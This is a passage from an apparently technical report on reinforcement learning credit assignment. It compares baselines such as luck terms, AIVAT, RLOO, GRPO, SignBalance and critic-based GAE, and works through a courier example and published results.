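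A second test had a delayed reward. The agent could pick up a key in the first room, collect ten apples in the second, and open a door in the third for a reward of 1 if it had the key. In the harder version, apples were worth 1 or 10 at random, so variation in the apple rewards could easily hide the effect of the key. An ordinary actor-critic method, which uses a learned state value, needed about three billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening the door. The new method quickly and consistently learned to open the door. With fixed apple rewards, both methods solved the task.

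"Luck" is broader in this method than in the definition of B. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that the term covers everything outside the agent's control at the moment of the action, including the agent's own later actions.

### Replaying the same luck with another action

Another way to get such a baseline is to train a model that predicts how a recorded run would have changed if the agent had acted differently while the environment's randomness stayed the same. Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) call this a counterfactual world model in *Look Back*. The baseline is the average return of several such alternatives, with actions drawn from the policy. After the courier's win on an easy day, the alternatives all have clear traffic, whereas ordinary reruns would have new traffic each time. Each alternative has a return of 20 or 10, so the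 average approaches V(easy, clear) = 15.

This model has to infer only what the traffic was and what reward each route would have given in it, not how often the risky route jams. Kim and colleagues prove that such counterfactual predictions can be exact even when the model has the wrong probabilities for the environment's noise. They also prove that these models can be easier to learn than ordinary world models when chance affects the next state much more than the action does, and they report better policies in such settings.

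The most direct training method uses pairs of outcomes that share the same randomness, which a simulator can produce. Without such pairs, Kim and colleagues train an ordinary diffusion model, which turns random noise into a predicted next state. They run it backwards to recover the noise behind the observed outcome, then forwards with a different action. Several accounts of what would have happened can fit the same observed probabilities, so the data alone may not determine which is right. Any of these accounts still leaves the policy gradient estimate correct on average.

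### Why a lucky win still scores +5

With V(s, z) as the baseline, the lucky win on an easy day scores 20 − 15 = +5, although the risky route was the wrong choice. The score has lower variance than it did with V(s) as the baseline, but it has the wrong sign on half of all days instead of a quarter. A safe delivery on a clear easy day now scores −5 because the risky route would have earned a higher reward that day, which the courier could not have known in the morning.

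The luck term B shows where the +5 comes from. Clear traffic on an easy day is worth +12 to a courier on the risky route, who receives 20 instead of the expected 8, and nothing to a courier on the safe route. For a single decision,

V(s, z) − V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) B(s, a, z)

so the baseline changes by the average luck over the two routes, which is +6. This removes only half of the luck from the risky win, and it takes 6 away from a safe delivery that involved no luck at all.

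Subtracting B itself removes the full 12 and leaves the advantage, 20 − 9 − 12 = −1. The table compares the three scores on an easy day.

| Route and traffic | Share of easy days | G − V(s) | G − V(s, z) | G − V(s) − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, clear | 20% | +11 | +5 | −1 |
| Risky, jammed | 30% | −9 | −5 | −1 |
| Safe, clear | 20% | +1 | −5 | +1 |
| Safe, jammed | 30% | +1 | +5 | +1 |

The variance of the update is 12 with the first score, 6 with the second and 0 with the third.

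B depends on the action, so it does not meet the independence condition. Subtracting it still leaves each action's average score unchanged, because B averages to zero over the possible chance outcomes after any given action.

But calculating B requires the expected value over the draw, here 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 0 = 8. That is the Q-value of the risky route, and a courier who knew it would not need the day's result to judge the route. In practice the agent has to estimate B, and some errors in the estimate matter much more than others.

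Suppose the courier knows that the traffic is clear 40% of the time but thinks a clear run pays 15 instead of 20. The estimated luck is then 15 − 6 = +9 for a win and 0 − 6 = −6 for a loss. The corrected scores are 11 − 9 = +2 and −9 + 6 = −3, which still average −1, so a wrong value adds noise but no bias. Now suppose the courier has the pay right but thinks the traffic is clear half the time. The estimated luck is +10 or −10, and the corrected score is +1 after either a win or a loss. A wrong probability adds bias that no amount of data will correct, and here it makes the risky route look exactly as good as the safe one.

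### Poker

In poker, the rules fix the probabilities of the cards, so only the values of positions need estimating. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2018) use this in *AIVAT*, a method for measuring how well someone plays. When a card is dealt, AIVAT compares the estimated value of the resulting position with the average over all the cards that could have been dealt, and subtracts the difference from the player's winnings. It does the same for the random choices of any player whose strategy the evaluator knows, such as a poker program that bluffs with a set probability. Each correction averages to zero, so the measurement is unbiased even if the value estimates are crude.

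Burch and colleagues reported that AIVAT can reduce the number of hands needed to reach a statistical conclusion in no-limit Texas hold'em by more than a factor of ten. The number of hands needed is proportional to the variance, so the variance falls by the same factor.

AIVAT measures a whole strategy, so it can remove the effects of a player's own random choices, which a learner needs to keep. For the courier, it would subtract the value of getting an easy day (+3), the advantage of the chosen route (−1) and the luck of the traffic (+12) from the lucky win:

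20 − 3 + 1 − 12 = 6

With exact values, every day gives 6, the courier's average pay. This measures the overall policy perfectly but contains no information about which route was better.

### Learning the luck term from recorded runs

Outside card games, an agent usually has to learn the probabilities as well. Pan and Schölkopf's 2024 method, off-policy direct advantage estimation, learns estimates of A, B and V together. "Off-policy" means that the recorded runs may come from a different policy μ, such as an older version of the agent. In this report's notation, the method minimises

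E_μ[ ( Σ γᵗ(rₜ − Âₜ − B̂ₜ) + γⁿV̂(sₙ) − V̂(s₀) )² ]

where the sum covers n steps, subject to two constraints:

Σₐ π(a | s) Â(s, a) = 0 for every state

E[ B̂ | s, a ] = 0 for every state and action

The expression inside the square rearranges the earlier decomposition of the return, so the true A, B and V make it zero on every run, whichever policy chose the actions. They are the only solution if μ has some chance of producing every possible transition.

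Without the second constraint, the method could not separate skill from luck. On an easy day, it could set every advantage to zero, count +11, −9 and +1 as the luck of a risky win, a risky loss and a safe delivery, and still fit every run perfectly. The constraint forbids this solution because the luck of the risky route would average 0.4 × 11 − 0.6 × 9 = −1.

Leaving out B does more harm when the data come from another policy. Pan and Schölkopf show this with a small example, to which we add numbers here. Suppose a gate opens half the time, and behind it the agent can go up for a reward of 1 or down for nothing. The current policy goes up nine times in ten, so the value of standing at the gate is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If the records come from an older policy that went up half the time, a fit with only Â and V̂ gives 0.34, no matter how many runs it uses. The same fit would give the correct 0.45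 with records from the current policy.

The first constraint is easy to enforce, by subtracting the policy's average from the network's output. The second requires an average over all possible next states, whose probabilities the agent does not know. Pan and Schölkopf therefore train a model that sorts what happens after each action into 16 categories, which play the part of nature's possible moves. The model estimates how likely each category was beforehand, p(z | s, a), and which one occurred, q(z | s, a, s′). Another network gives each category a value g, and the luck estimate is

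B̂ = Σ_z q(z | s, a, s′) g(s, a, z) − Σ_z p(z | s, a) g(s, a, z)

Two categories, clear and jammed, would be enough for the courier. The estimate then has the same form as the calculations above, so errors in p introduce bias.

### Results in games

Pan and Schölkopf tested the method on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, two with deterministic moves and three with random ones. They compared it with versions that left out B or both corrections, and with Tree Backup, an older method that gives less weight to steps the current policy would be unlikely to take. Each agent trained for 10 million frames. These are the average scores over 20 runs when the methods used 32 steps at a time:

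| Game | Moves | No correction | A only | A and B | Tree Backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Deterministic | 3,179 | 8,120 | 7,372 | 10,140 |
| Space Invaders | Deterministic | 308 | 12,560 | 14,970 | 17,374 |
| Asterix | Random | 2 | 215 | 269 | 39 |
| Freeway | Random | 8 | 59 | 63 | 5 |
| Seaquest | Random | 4 | 822 | 1,225 | 266 |

Adding B helped in all three random games, most of all in Seaquest. It made no clear difference in Breakout, as expected, since B is zero there. Space Invaders, the other deterministic game, was an exception. Pan and Schölkopf think this is because the agent cannot see that game's full state, so some of what happens looks random to it. Tree Backup was the best method in both deterministic games at this setting, so the advantage of modelling luck is specific to games that involve chance. Modelling luck also increased the time to train one agent from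 two hours to about 15, largely because the model of nature's moves used a large neural network, which was easier to train than a smaller one. The model also had to learn to reconstruct each game screen, which takes much more computing with the more detailed screens of full Atari games.

Pan and Schölkopf's 2026 version avoids that reconstruction by compressing each screen into a short list of numbers and making 16 predictions of the next list. Training gradually concentrates on the closest prediction, so different predictions come to represent different outcomes. Eight predictions worked almost as well as 16, but four did noticeably worse. The extra computation was negligible, which made full Atari games practical.

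They trained on 47 games for 20 million frames each. With a moderately enlarged network, the agent matched Rainbow, a well-known earlier agent trained for 200 million frames. Rainbow's network was smaller, however. When Rainbow used the same type of larger network, the new agent needed image-processing layers four times as wide as before to reach a comparable score, still with a tenth of the data.

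Fixing B̂ at zero and leaving the rest of the agent unchanged tests the luck term more directly. This change lowered the average score over the middle half of the results from 2.79 to 1.75. Learning from one step at a time instead of 16 reduced it more, to 1.05. Atari games are deterministic by design, so most of this "luck" consists of things the agent could not see. The rest comes from a standard test setting in which the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action. Mao and colleagues excluded Atari from their experiments because it has no outside input process to condition on. B can still be useful there because its definition depends on what the agent could predict.

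### What the agent has to know about chance

All of these corrections need a record of the chance event or a model of it. An agent that books flights on the live web may have neither. If a page fails to load, the log records the failure, but not how likely it was or whether another site would have failed at the same moment. In Sakib's simulated back office, by contrast, the simulator draws the tool faults itself, so a designer could save the full schedule of faults and would know their probability. A baseline could use that schedule if the simulator fixed it in advance, but it could not safely use the number of faults the model ran into, because that number rises as the model makes more calls.

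## Comparing several attempts at the same problem

When a language model answers a math problem without outside input and a program checks the answer, there are no outside events, such as traffic or tool faults, to record and subtract. The state baseline is just the model's expected reward on that prompt. PPO estimates it with a critic, a second large network that takes more memory and must also be trained. Most recent methods instead have the model answer each prompt several times and use the average reward as a group baseline. Zeng and colleagues describe this as the dominant approach in practice, usually with no more than 32 attempts per prompt because generating text takes a lot of computation.

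Like the reruns in VinePPO, the group average gives a Monte Carlo estimate of V, but only for the start of the answer. It needs no extra runs because the model also trains on every attempt in the group.

### Leaving one attempt out

Let R₁, …, R_G be the rewards of G attempts at one prompt, and R̄ their mean. Three methods turn these rewards into scores:

- Leave-one-out REINFORCE (RLOO), which Kool, van Hoof and Welling proposed in 2019, compares each attempt with the average of the others: Rᵢ − (sum of the other rewards) / (G − 1).
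- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, subtracts the mean of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation σ: (Rᵢ − R̄) / σ.
- Dr. GRPO, a 2025 revision, drops the division: Rᵢ − R̄.

The attempts are independent, so the RLOO baseline does not depend on the attempt it is subtracted from, and the expected gradient stays correct. The plain group mean breaks this condition, because R̄ includes Rᵢ. The harm turns out to be slight. The other rewards add up to GR̄ − Rᵢ, so the RLOO score is

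Rᵢ − (GR̄ − Rᵢ) / (G − 1) = G / (G − 1) × (Rᵢ − R̄)

Subtracting the plain mean therefore gives exactly the RLOO score times (G − 1)/G. If two of eight attempts are correct, a correct one scores 0.75 with the plain mean and 0.857 with RLOO, while a wrong one scores −0.25 with the plain mean and −0.286 with RLOO. Each plain-mean score is 7/8 of the RLOO score. Han and Hu (2026) point out in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that a slightly larger learning rate makes up for this factor, so RLOO and Dr. GRPO are the same method in practice.

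All three methods give every token in an answer the same score, whereas VinePPO scores each step. GRPO also averages its loss over the tokens of each answer, so a token in a long answer counts for less than one in a short answer. Dr. GRPO removes that averaging too.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model succeeds on a prompt with probability p. Without the division, the expected update is proportional to ∇p, the direction that raises the success rate fastest. The standard deviation is close to √(p(1 − p)) in a large group, so GRPO's expected update is about

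∇p / √(p(1 − p))

Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies ∇p by 2 when p = 0.5, by 3.3 when p = 0.1 and by 10 when p = 0.01. GRPO therefore gives extra weight to prompts that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves, and it no longer maximises the average success rate. Zeng and colleagues leave out the division, citing earlier work which found that it biases the objective without improving results.

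The direction for any single prompt is still ∇p, and this holds for far more scoring rules than GRPO's. Take any rule that looks only at whether an attempt succeeded and how many of the others did. Let u be the average score it gives a correct attempt and w the average score it gives a wrong one, counting groups of every composition. The average of R∇log π is ∇p, and the average of (1 − R)∇log π is −∇p. Since the other attempts are independent of this one, the expected update is

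u∇p − w∇p = (u − w)∇p

With right-or-wrong rewards, such rules all favour the same kinds of answer within a prompt on average, though they can differ in how noisy they are and how much weight they give each prompt. Clipping and averaging over answer length complicate this somewhat. This result changes how we might interpret two recent criticisms of GRPO.

### Borrowing from other prompts

With a group of four attempts, RLOO's baseline for each attempt is rough because it averages only the other three results. If the model succeeds half the time, that average has a standard error of 0.29. Zeng and colleagues reduce this error with a shrinkage baseline, which pulls each prompt's average toward the average of the other prompts in the batch. The idea goes back to the statistician Charles Stein, who showed in the 1950s that when estimating three or more means at once, moving the estimates toward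 a common value can lower the total error.

Their baseline for one attempt is

b = (1 − λ) × (mean of the prompt's other attempts) + λ × (mean of the other prompts)

The best weight, for a batch of n prompts, is

λ = (n − 1)/n × v / (v + s)

where v is the average variance of the first mean due to sampling, and s is the variance of the true success rates across prompts. The noisier the prompt's own average, or the more alike the prompts, the more the baseline relies on the rest of the batch.

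Suppose half of the prompts have a success rate of 0.2 and half 0.8, with four attempts at each. Then v = 0.16/3 = 0.053 and s = 0.09, so λ is about 0.37 in a large batch. If two of the other three attempts at a prompt succeeded, an attempt's baseline is about 0.60 instead of 0.67. The average squared error of the baseline falls from 0.053 to 0.034.

This baseline is a deliberately biased estimate of V for one prompt, but the gradient remains unbiased because no part of the baseline uses the attempt it is subtracted from. Zeng and colleagues estimate even λ using only the other prompts.

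In experiments, the method's relative improvement over RLOO was 2.3% to 5.5% on mathematics tests and 4.8% to 15.2% on logic puzzles. For a small model trained on GSM8K with two, four and eight attempts per prompt, shrinkage reached 55.2%, 57.3% and 58.9%, while the best of the other baselines reached 54.8%, 56.5% and 58.3%. These differences are small, but they are averages over five runs and all favor shrinkage.

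Zeng and colleagues also measured the variance of the gradient during training and found it 11.2%, 17.4%, 31.6% and 67.1% lower than with RLOO in four experiments. The baseline alone probably doesn't explain the largest reduction. With four attempts per prompt, as in their mathematics experiments, RLOO's noisy baseline makes the variance of a score about a third larger than a perfect baseline would, so even a perfect baseline should reduce the variance by only about a quarter. Part of the reduction may arise because the two runs had trained different models by the time their variances were compared.

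### When the attempts come from a different policy

So far we have assumed that the model being trained also wrote the attempts. In practice, one program usually generates the text and another updates the model, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The attempts may also come from an older version of the model. Trainers correct for these differences by multiplying each update by the importance ratio ρ, the probability under the policy being trained divided by the probability under the policy that wrote the text. They often clip ρ to avoid extreme values, which can make the average update depend on the baseline.

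The courier can show why. Suppose the records come from an old policy that took each route half the time on easy days, while the current policy takes the risky route 80% of the time. The ratio is 1.6 for the risky route and 0.4 for the safe one, and ∇log π is 0.2 and −0.8. The average of ρ∇log π is

0.5 × 1.6 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0

so any constant baseline drops out, as before. Now clip the ratios to the range from 0.8 to 1.2:

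0.5 × 1.2 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = −0.2

Raising the baseline by 1 now adds 0.2 to the average update. The average update is −0.44 with a baseline of 9, which correctly makes the risky route less likely, but +0.76 with a baseline of 15, which wrongly makes it more likely.

In their October 2026 note, Han and Hu propose estimating the covariance between the reward and the weighted gradient ρ∇log π, which does not change when every reward rises by the same amount. Without clipping, this covariance is the ordinary policy gradient if ρ is the ratio for the whole answer. Subtracting the group mean estimates the covariance correctly, up to the usual factor, even with clipping. The scores in a group add up to zero, so an offset like the −0.2 above cancels if it is the same for every answer.

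GRPO, however, uses a separate ratio for each token. The offset at each token then depends on the text before it, so the total offset differs from answer to answer and no longer cancels. Han and Hu prove that the group mean leaves a bias equal to the covariance between the reward and this total. Score centering removes the bias by subtracting the average weighted gradient over all possible next tokens at each position. Averaging over next tokens is practical because the vocabulary is finite, but there are too many possible answers to average over whole answers.

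Switching to whole-answer ratios avoids the bias, but each one is the product of all the token ratios, so small discrepancies can multiply into very large weights over a long text. Han and Hu offer proofs but no experiments, so it is not clear how much the bias matters in real training runs.

### Is the group baseline biased?

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, claim a more basic fault, one that would exist even without clipping. If all attempts at a prompt succeed or all fail, every score is zero and the group does not change the model, a difficulty that belongs with sparse rewards. Yang and colleagues therefore look only at groups with mixed results. In those groups, the average success rate is

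(p − pᴳ) / (1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ)

With eight attempts per group and a true success rate of 0.1, 43% of groups contain no success. Leaving them out raises the average baseline in the remaining groups to 0.176. This baseline is therefore too high on average for hard prompts and, by symmetry, too low for easy ones.

Yang and colleagues conclude that correct answers to hard prompts get too little credit, and wrong answers to easy prompts too little penalty. But the current version of their paper also states that the bias is conditional on mixed results and that, over all groups, the baseline is right on average. Their formulas give these averages for the same prompt:

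| Average | With the true success rate | All groups | Mixed groups only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.176 |
| Score of a correct answer | 0.900 | 0.788 | 0.788 |
| Score of a wrong answer | −0.100 | −0.088 | −0.168 |

A correct answer scores 0.788 instead of the 0.9 it should. The shortfall comes from using the plain group mean, which multiplies the score by 7/8 on every prompt. RLOO removes this factor. The selection of groups has almost no effect on the shortfall, because eight correct answers in a row are so rare on this prompt.

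Groups with uniform results contribute zero to the gradient, but they still count in the average. The average update over all groups is 7/8 of the true gradient. Since 57% of the groups are mixed, the average update from a mixed group is 0.875 / 0.57, or about 1.5 times the true gradient. It points in the right direction and is too large by just enough to make up for the groups that contribute nothing. Without the division by σ, the conditional bias therefore needs no correction. This is still true if the trainer replaces uniform groups with groups from new prompts, as the GRPO variant DAPO does, because prompts that produce fewer mixed groups are then used proportionally less often. The balance between prompts would change only if the trainer kept retrying the same prompt until its results were mixed.

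Because GRPO divides by σ, small groups weaken the extra emphasis it puts on hard prompts, which is a drawback only if that emphasis is wanted. With the exact mean and standard deviation, a correct answer at p = 0.1 would have an advantage of 3. In groups of eight, its advantage averages 2.09 and can never exceed √7, or about 2.65.

### Reweighting by difficulty

Yang and colleagues' remedy, history-aware adaptive difficulty weighting (HA-DW), keeps a running estimate C of the model's accuracy over recent batches. It then multiplies each score by

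κ × exp(±|R̄ − C|)

where κ is a constant. The sign is positive for correct answers to prompts that look harder than C and for wrong answers to prompts that look easier, and negative for the rest. If C is 0.5 and one attempt in eight succeeds, the exponential multiplies the correct answer's score by 1.45 and the wrong answers' scores by 0.69.

Yang and colleagues added HA-DW to GRPO and two variants, on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Average accuracy rose by 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points on mathematics tests and by 1.6 to 3.4 on programming tests. Of 63 test scores, only three fell. Models trained with HA-DW wrote longer answers, so they also compared GRPO with and without it after generating the same total amount of text. The mathematics average was still higher with HA-DW, at 48.0 against 46.5. Doubling the group from eight to 16 attempts without HA-DW raised the average only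 to about 47.0.

These gains don't show that the method works by removing a bias. By the argument about scoring rules, HA-DW changes how much weight each prompt gets. With C at 0.5 and large groups, it raises the weight of prompts with success rates of 0.1 or 0.9, relative to a prompt at 0.5, by a factor of about 1.4. This reweighting can help training for other reasons, such as by shifting effort to problems the model has begun to solve. Most of the gain on MATH did come from the harder problems.

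A direct check of the bias is also unconvincing. Yang and colleagues chose prompts on which exactly one of eight attempts had succeeded, 50 from each of two datasets, and tried each prompt 128 times. The true success rate was below one in eight on 24 prompts from one dataset and 15 from the other, which they take as evidence that the correct answers had received too little credit. But it was one in eight or higher on the other 26 and 35 prompts.

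Giving more weight to rare successes is also risky if the reward is unreliable. When Yang and colleagues flipped the rewards on some hard prompts, HA-DW's lead over plain GRPO shrank from 2.2 points to 0.6.

### Right answers from guesses

Even a correct reward can give credit to bad reasoning. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that picks a letter at random is right a quarter of the time, and the checking program gives those guesses the same reward as correct answers reached by reasoning.

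The luck here is in the model's choice of token, which it made without good reason. The luck term B is zero because the reward is certain once the model has written the correct letter. That letter therefore has a Q-value of 1 and a positive advantage, and more attempts and better baselines would only confirm this. Increasing the letter's probability helps on this question but may not help on the next one.

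Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, argue that GRPO makes the problem worse, because it gives the largest scores to rare successes. With n⁺ correct and n⁻ wrong attempts, the mean reward is n⁺/G and the standard deviation is √(n⁺n⁻)/G. A correct attempt therefore scores

(1 − n⁺/G) / (√(n⁺n⁻)/G) = n⁻ / √(n⁺n⁻) = √(n⁻/n⁺)

and a wrong one scores −√(n⁺/n⁻). In a group of 16 with eight successes, each success scores 1. A lone success scores √15, or 3.87, whether the model reasoned or guessed. PPO-style clipping does not prevent this, because it limits the probability ratio and not the score.

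Wang and colleagues use the term "spurious advantage" for the part of the score that comes from guessing. To estimate it, they assume that the model reasons its way to the correct answer with probability p_r and otherwise guesses, and that a guess is right with probability p_g. If p_r = 0.1 on a four-choice question, where p_g = 0.25, guesses contribute 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 of the total success rate of 0.325, or 69% of the correct answers.

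On such questions, though, a model that guesses at random gets exactly one of 16 answers right in only about 5% of groups. On average it gets four right, and each success in a group with four scores 1.73. A lone lucky guess is more likely when there are more possible answers. If the answer is one of the 21 whole numbers from −10 to 10 and the model guesses among them, 37% of groups contain exactly one success.

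Short answers like these turn out to be common in MATH, which is usually thought of as a test with open answers. Wang and colleagues sorted the 7,399 training problems whose answers they could extract by the form of the answer. They counted a form as bounded if a random answer of that form would be right at least 0.5% of the time:

| Form of answer | Share of problems | Chance of a correct guess |
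|---|---|---|
| Whole number from −10 to 10 | 24.41% | 4.76% |
| Other whole number from −100 to 100 | 22.99% | 0.50% |
| Simple fraction | 7.51% | 1.00% |
| One of a few listed options | 0.62% | 20.00% |
| Percentage | 0.42% | 0.99% |

Together these make up 55.95% of the problems. That total depends on a generous threshold, because it includes the second row, where the chance is one in 201, or just under 0.5% before rounding. Without that row, the share is 33%. Averaged over all the problems, even someone who knows the form of the answer would guess correctly only about 1.5% of the time. Always giving the common answer "2" works a little better and is right 2.69% of the time. The share of bounded answers is highest among the easiest problems, at 69.2%, and falls to 45.9% among the hardest.

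Wang and colleagues identify a third setting, in which agents search for information before answering. The reward depends only on the final answer, so an agent that reaches it directly gets the same score as one that reaches it after many useless searches.

### SignBalance

Their alternative, SignBalance, gives every correct attempt in a mixed group a score of 1 and every wrong attempt a score of −n⁺/n⁻, so that the scores again add up to zero. Wang and colleagues describe the size of the score as independent of the group's composition. That is true only for correct attempts, as a comparison for groups of 16 makes clear:

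| Correct attempts | RLOO, correct / wrong | GRPO, correct / wrong | SignBalance, correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.00 / −0.07 | +3.87 / −0.26 | +1.00 / −0.07 |
| 8 | +0.53 / −0.53 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +1.00 / −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.07 / −1.00 | +0.26 / −3.87 | +1.00 / −15.00 |

SignBalance lowers the score of a lone success to its RLOO value, but it gives a lone failure a score of −15. In every row, its scores are GRPO's multiplied by √(n⁺/n⁻). This changes only the weight of the group, so a correct guess still gets the same credit as a correct reasoned answer within it. Compared with a prompt at a success rate of 0.5, a prompt at 0.1 gets about 1.5 times as much weight under GRPO, the same weight under RLOO, and 0.56 times as much under SignBalance, averaged over groups of 16. For a prompt at 0.9, the figures are 1.5, 1 and about 4. SignBalance therefore shifts training toward prompts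 that the model already solves most of the time.

Wang and colleagues trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on MATH, with 16 attempts per problem, and tested it on four sets of open questions and four with bounded answers. These are some of the scores:

| Test | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | RLOO | DAPO | SignBalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (open) | 49.89 | 48.90 | 49.20 | 48.82 | 49.66 |
| MATH-500 (open) | 56.60 | 55.60 | 55.80 | 55.40 | 53.60 |
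| SAT-Math (bounded) | 65.62 | 68.75 | 67.19 | 71.88 | 71.88 |
| AQuA (bounded) | 29.53 | 25.98 | 30.71 | 36.22 | 35.43 |
| Average of all eight | 34.24 | 34.23 | 34.75 | 36.27 | 36.61 |

SignBalance had the best average and improved most on the bounded tests. It scored slightly below GRPO on GSM8K and three points below it on MATH-500, where it had the lowest score of the eight training methods compared. Some of the gains come from only a few questions. The SAT-Math percentages are consistent with a 64-question test on which SignBalance got four more answers right than GRPO. Wang and colleagues also picked each run's best checkpoint by its average on the same eight tests, though they show that SignBalance stayed ahead of GRPO for most of training.

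The results for Dr. GRPO and RLOO count against the proposed explanation. Neither method divides by the standard deviation, so neither gives a lone success a score above 1. If the large scores for lucky guesses were the main problem, both should have done clearly better than GRPO. But Dr. GRPO's average was the same as GRPO's, and its AQuA score was lower. RLOO's average was only half a point higher. SignBalance's gains may instead come from the extra weight on easier prompts.

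Wang and colleagues offer two sample answers as further evidence. In one, the models had to find the largest factor of 54,321 other than the number itself. The GRPO-trained model correctly calculated 18,107 but then chose the letter of a different option, while the model trained with SignBalance chose the right letter. The researchers read this as a sign that GRPO had taught the model a shortcut for picking letters, but two selected examples can't establish that.

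With a 3-billion-parameter model, SignBalance averaged 43.78 on a harder set of eight tests, against 42.80 for GRPO. It had the top score on every test except MATH-500, where DAPO beat it. With a 7-billion-parameter search agent, SignBalance averaged 37.80 on six sets of questions, against 36.00 for Search-R1, whose training setup it shares. StepSearch, which also rewards individual steps, had the top score on MuSiQue, where answers require several linked searches. It scored 19.53 there, against 17.50 for SignBalance.

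## When the critic is wrong

A group baseline needs no critic, but it gives every token in an answer the same score. To score each action separately from a single run, methods such as PPO use a critic, whose estimates contain errors. The effect of an error depends on whether the estimate serves as the baseline or replaces later rewards through bootstrapping.

### The error formula

Write the critic's estimate of a state as V(s) + e(s), where V is the true value and e the error. A TD error computed with this critic contains two mistakes:

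δ̂ₜ = δₜ + γe(sₜ₊₁) − e(sₜ)

GAE adds up the TD errors with weights 1, γλ, (γλ)² and so on. Each later state therefore appears twice, once as the state a step leads to and once as the state the next step starts from. The state l + 1 steps ahead has weight γ(γλ)ˡ the first time and −(γλ)ˡ⁺¹ the second, which leaves γ(1 − λ)(γλ)ˡ. Only the present state appears once. So

error in Âₜ = −e(sₜ) + γ(1 − λ) Σ (γλ)ˡ e(sₜ₊ₗ₊₁), summed over l = 0, 1, 2, …

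*Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces* (2026) contains a version of this formula before the terms are combined.

The first term comes from the baseline and is the same for every action, so it adds noise but leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The second term comes from bootstrapping and depends on the states the agent reaches after acting. It biases the gradient toward actions that lead to states the critic overestimates, unless the critic's errors are the same on average after every action.

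For an example, take the first of the courier's three deliveries, in easy conditions, with γ = 1 and each route equally likely. The two remaining deliveries are worth 12 on average after either route, so V = 21. But suppose the risky route ends in a part of town where the critic expects 15 from them. With λ = 0, the average scores are

- risky: 8 + 15 − 21 = +2
- safe: 10 + 12 − 21 = +1

The true advantages are −1 for the risky route and +1 for the other, so the average update should be −0.5, away from the risky route. If the critic overrates the risky route by 3, that route's score becomes 2 and the average update becomes 0.5 × 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = +0.25, toward the risky route. Overrating the starting state by 5 does less harm because it lowers both scores equally, to −6 and −4, and the average update is still −0.5.

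Raising λ in GAE protects well against brief critic errors but very little against lasting ones. If the critic overrates only the first state after the risky route, the bias in that route's score is 3(1 − λ), which is 0.15 at λ = 0.95. But an error of size c that lasts for N steps produces a bias of c(1 − λᴺ). At λ = 0.95, that is about half of c after 14 steps and 99% of it after 100. With a language model, an error can last for hundreds of tokens, because a mistaken assumption stays in the text and the critic can keep missing it.

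### Measurements on simulated robots

In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues tested the critics of PPO and TRPO on simulated walking and hopping robots. The critics predicted their training targets accurately, even on new data, but their predictions of actual returns on new data were off by about 50%. Part of this error may come from luck in the returns, which even a perfect critic could not predict. A critic can match its training targets and still be wrong about the rewards because, with λ = 0.95, those targets are built largely from its own earlier predictions.

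Ilyas and colleagues then checked how much noise the critic removed. They computed the gradient repeatedly from the same policy and measured how well the results agreed, using three baselines: the learned critic, zero, and a "true" value function fitted to five million state-action pairs from the current policy. The "true" values made the gradients agree much better than the learned critic did. With about 2,000 steps per update, which is typical of such programs, the learned critic was only slightly better than the zero baseline.

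Even so, agents trained without a baseline earned almost ten times less reward than agents trained with one. Ilyas and colleagues ask whether critics help in some way besides reducing variance. The committal behaviour that Chung and colleagues later found in bandits might explain the gap, but nobody has shown that it does.

A common measure of a critic is its explained variance,

1 − Var(G − V̂) / Var(G)

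which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a constant. In *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025), a conventional critic for agents that handle customer requests scored 0.41 on new retail tasks, the kind it was trained on, and 0.28 on airline tasks. The measure can also be negative, in which case the critic adds more noise than it removes. *EVPO* (2026) reports that its sign reliably predicts whether a critic helps or hurts a language model's training. But a critic with a high explained variance may still be unable to compare actions, as Kazemnejad and colleagues found.

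### Why PPO failed on long answers

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) traced a failure of PPO to its critic. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model to solve problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, by reasoning at length. With standard settings, its answers quickly became much shorter and its accuracy fell. The program that checked the answers did not reward them for being short, so the researchers looked for the cause in the advantage estimates.

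Yuan and colleagues attribute the collapse in length partly to how the critic was initialised. Trainers often initialise the critic from a reward model, a network that scores finished answers. Such a model gives low scores to unfinished text, so its scores tend to rise as the answer goes on. Each TD error is then positive on average, which makes the advantages too high, especially for early tokens.

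The error formula suggests that the critic misleads the model when its errors differ between possible next tokens, since an error shared by all of them would cancel. Suppose a model can finish now, with a 0.5 chance of being right, or check its work first, which raises the chance to 0.6. If the critic underrates nearly finished text by 0.1 and unfinished text by 0.3, its estimates are 0.4 for finishing and 0.3 for checking, so the model learns to stop early.

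The other cause was the critic's training target. With λ = 0.95, the final reward has a weight of only about 0.006 in the target for a token 100 places earlier, so the real outcome hardly corrects the critic's value estimates for early tokens.

Yuan and colleagues made two changes to PPO and called the result VC-PPO. Before training the policy, they froze it, used it to generate answers, and trained the critic on the actual rewards. During training, they kept λ = 1 for the critic's targets but used a lower λ for the policy's advantages. In runs limited to about 8,000 tokens, accuracy on the AIME was 5.6% with PPO, 35.8% with GRPO and 41.9% with VC-PPO.

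They also argue that the critic's values add no bias to the policy gradient, whatever λ produced them. But their derivation removes only the baseline term. The critic's later values remain in the formula, and they cause the bias.

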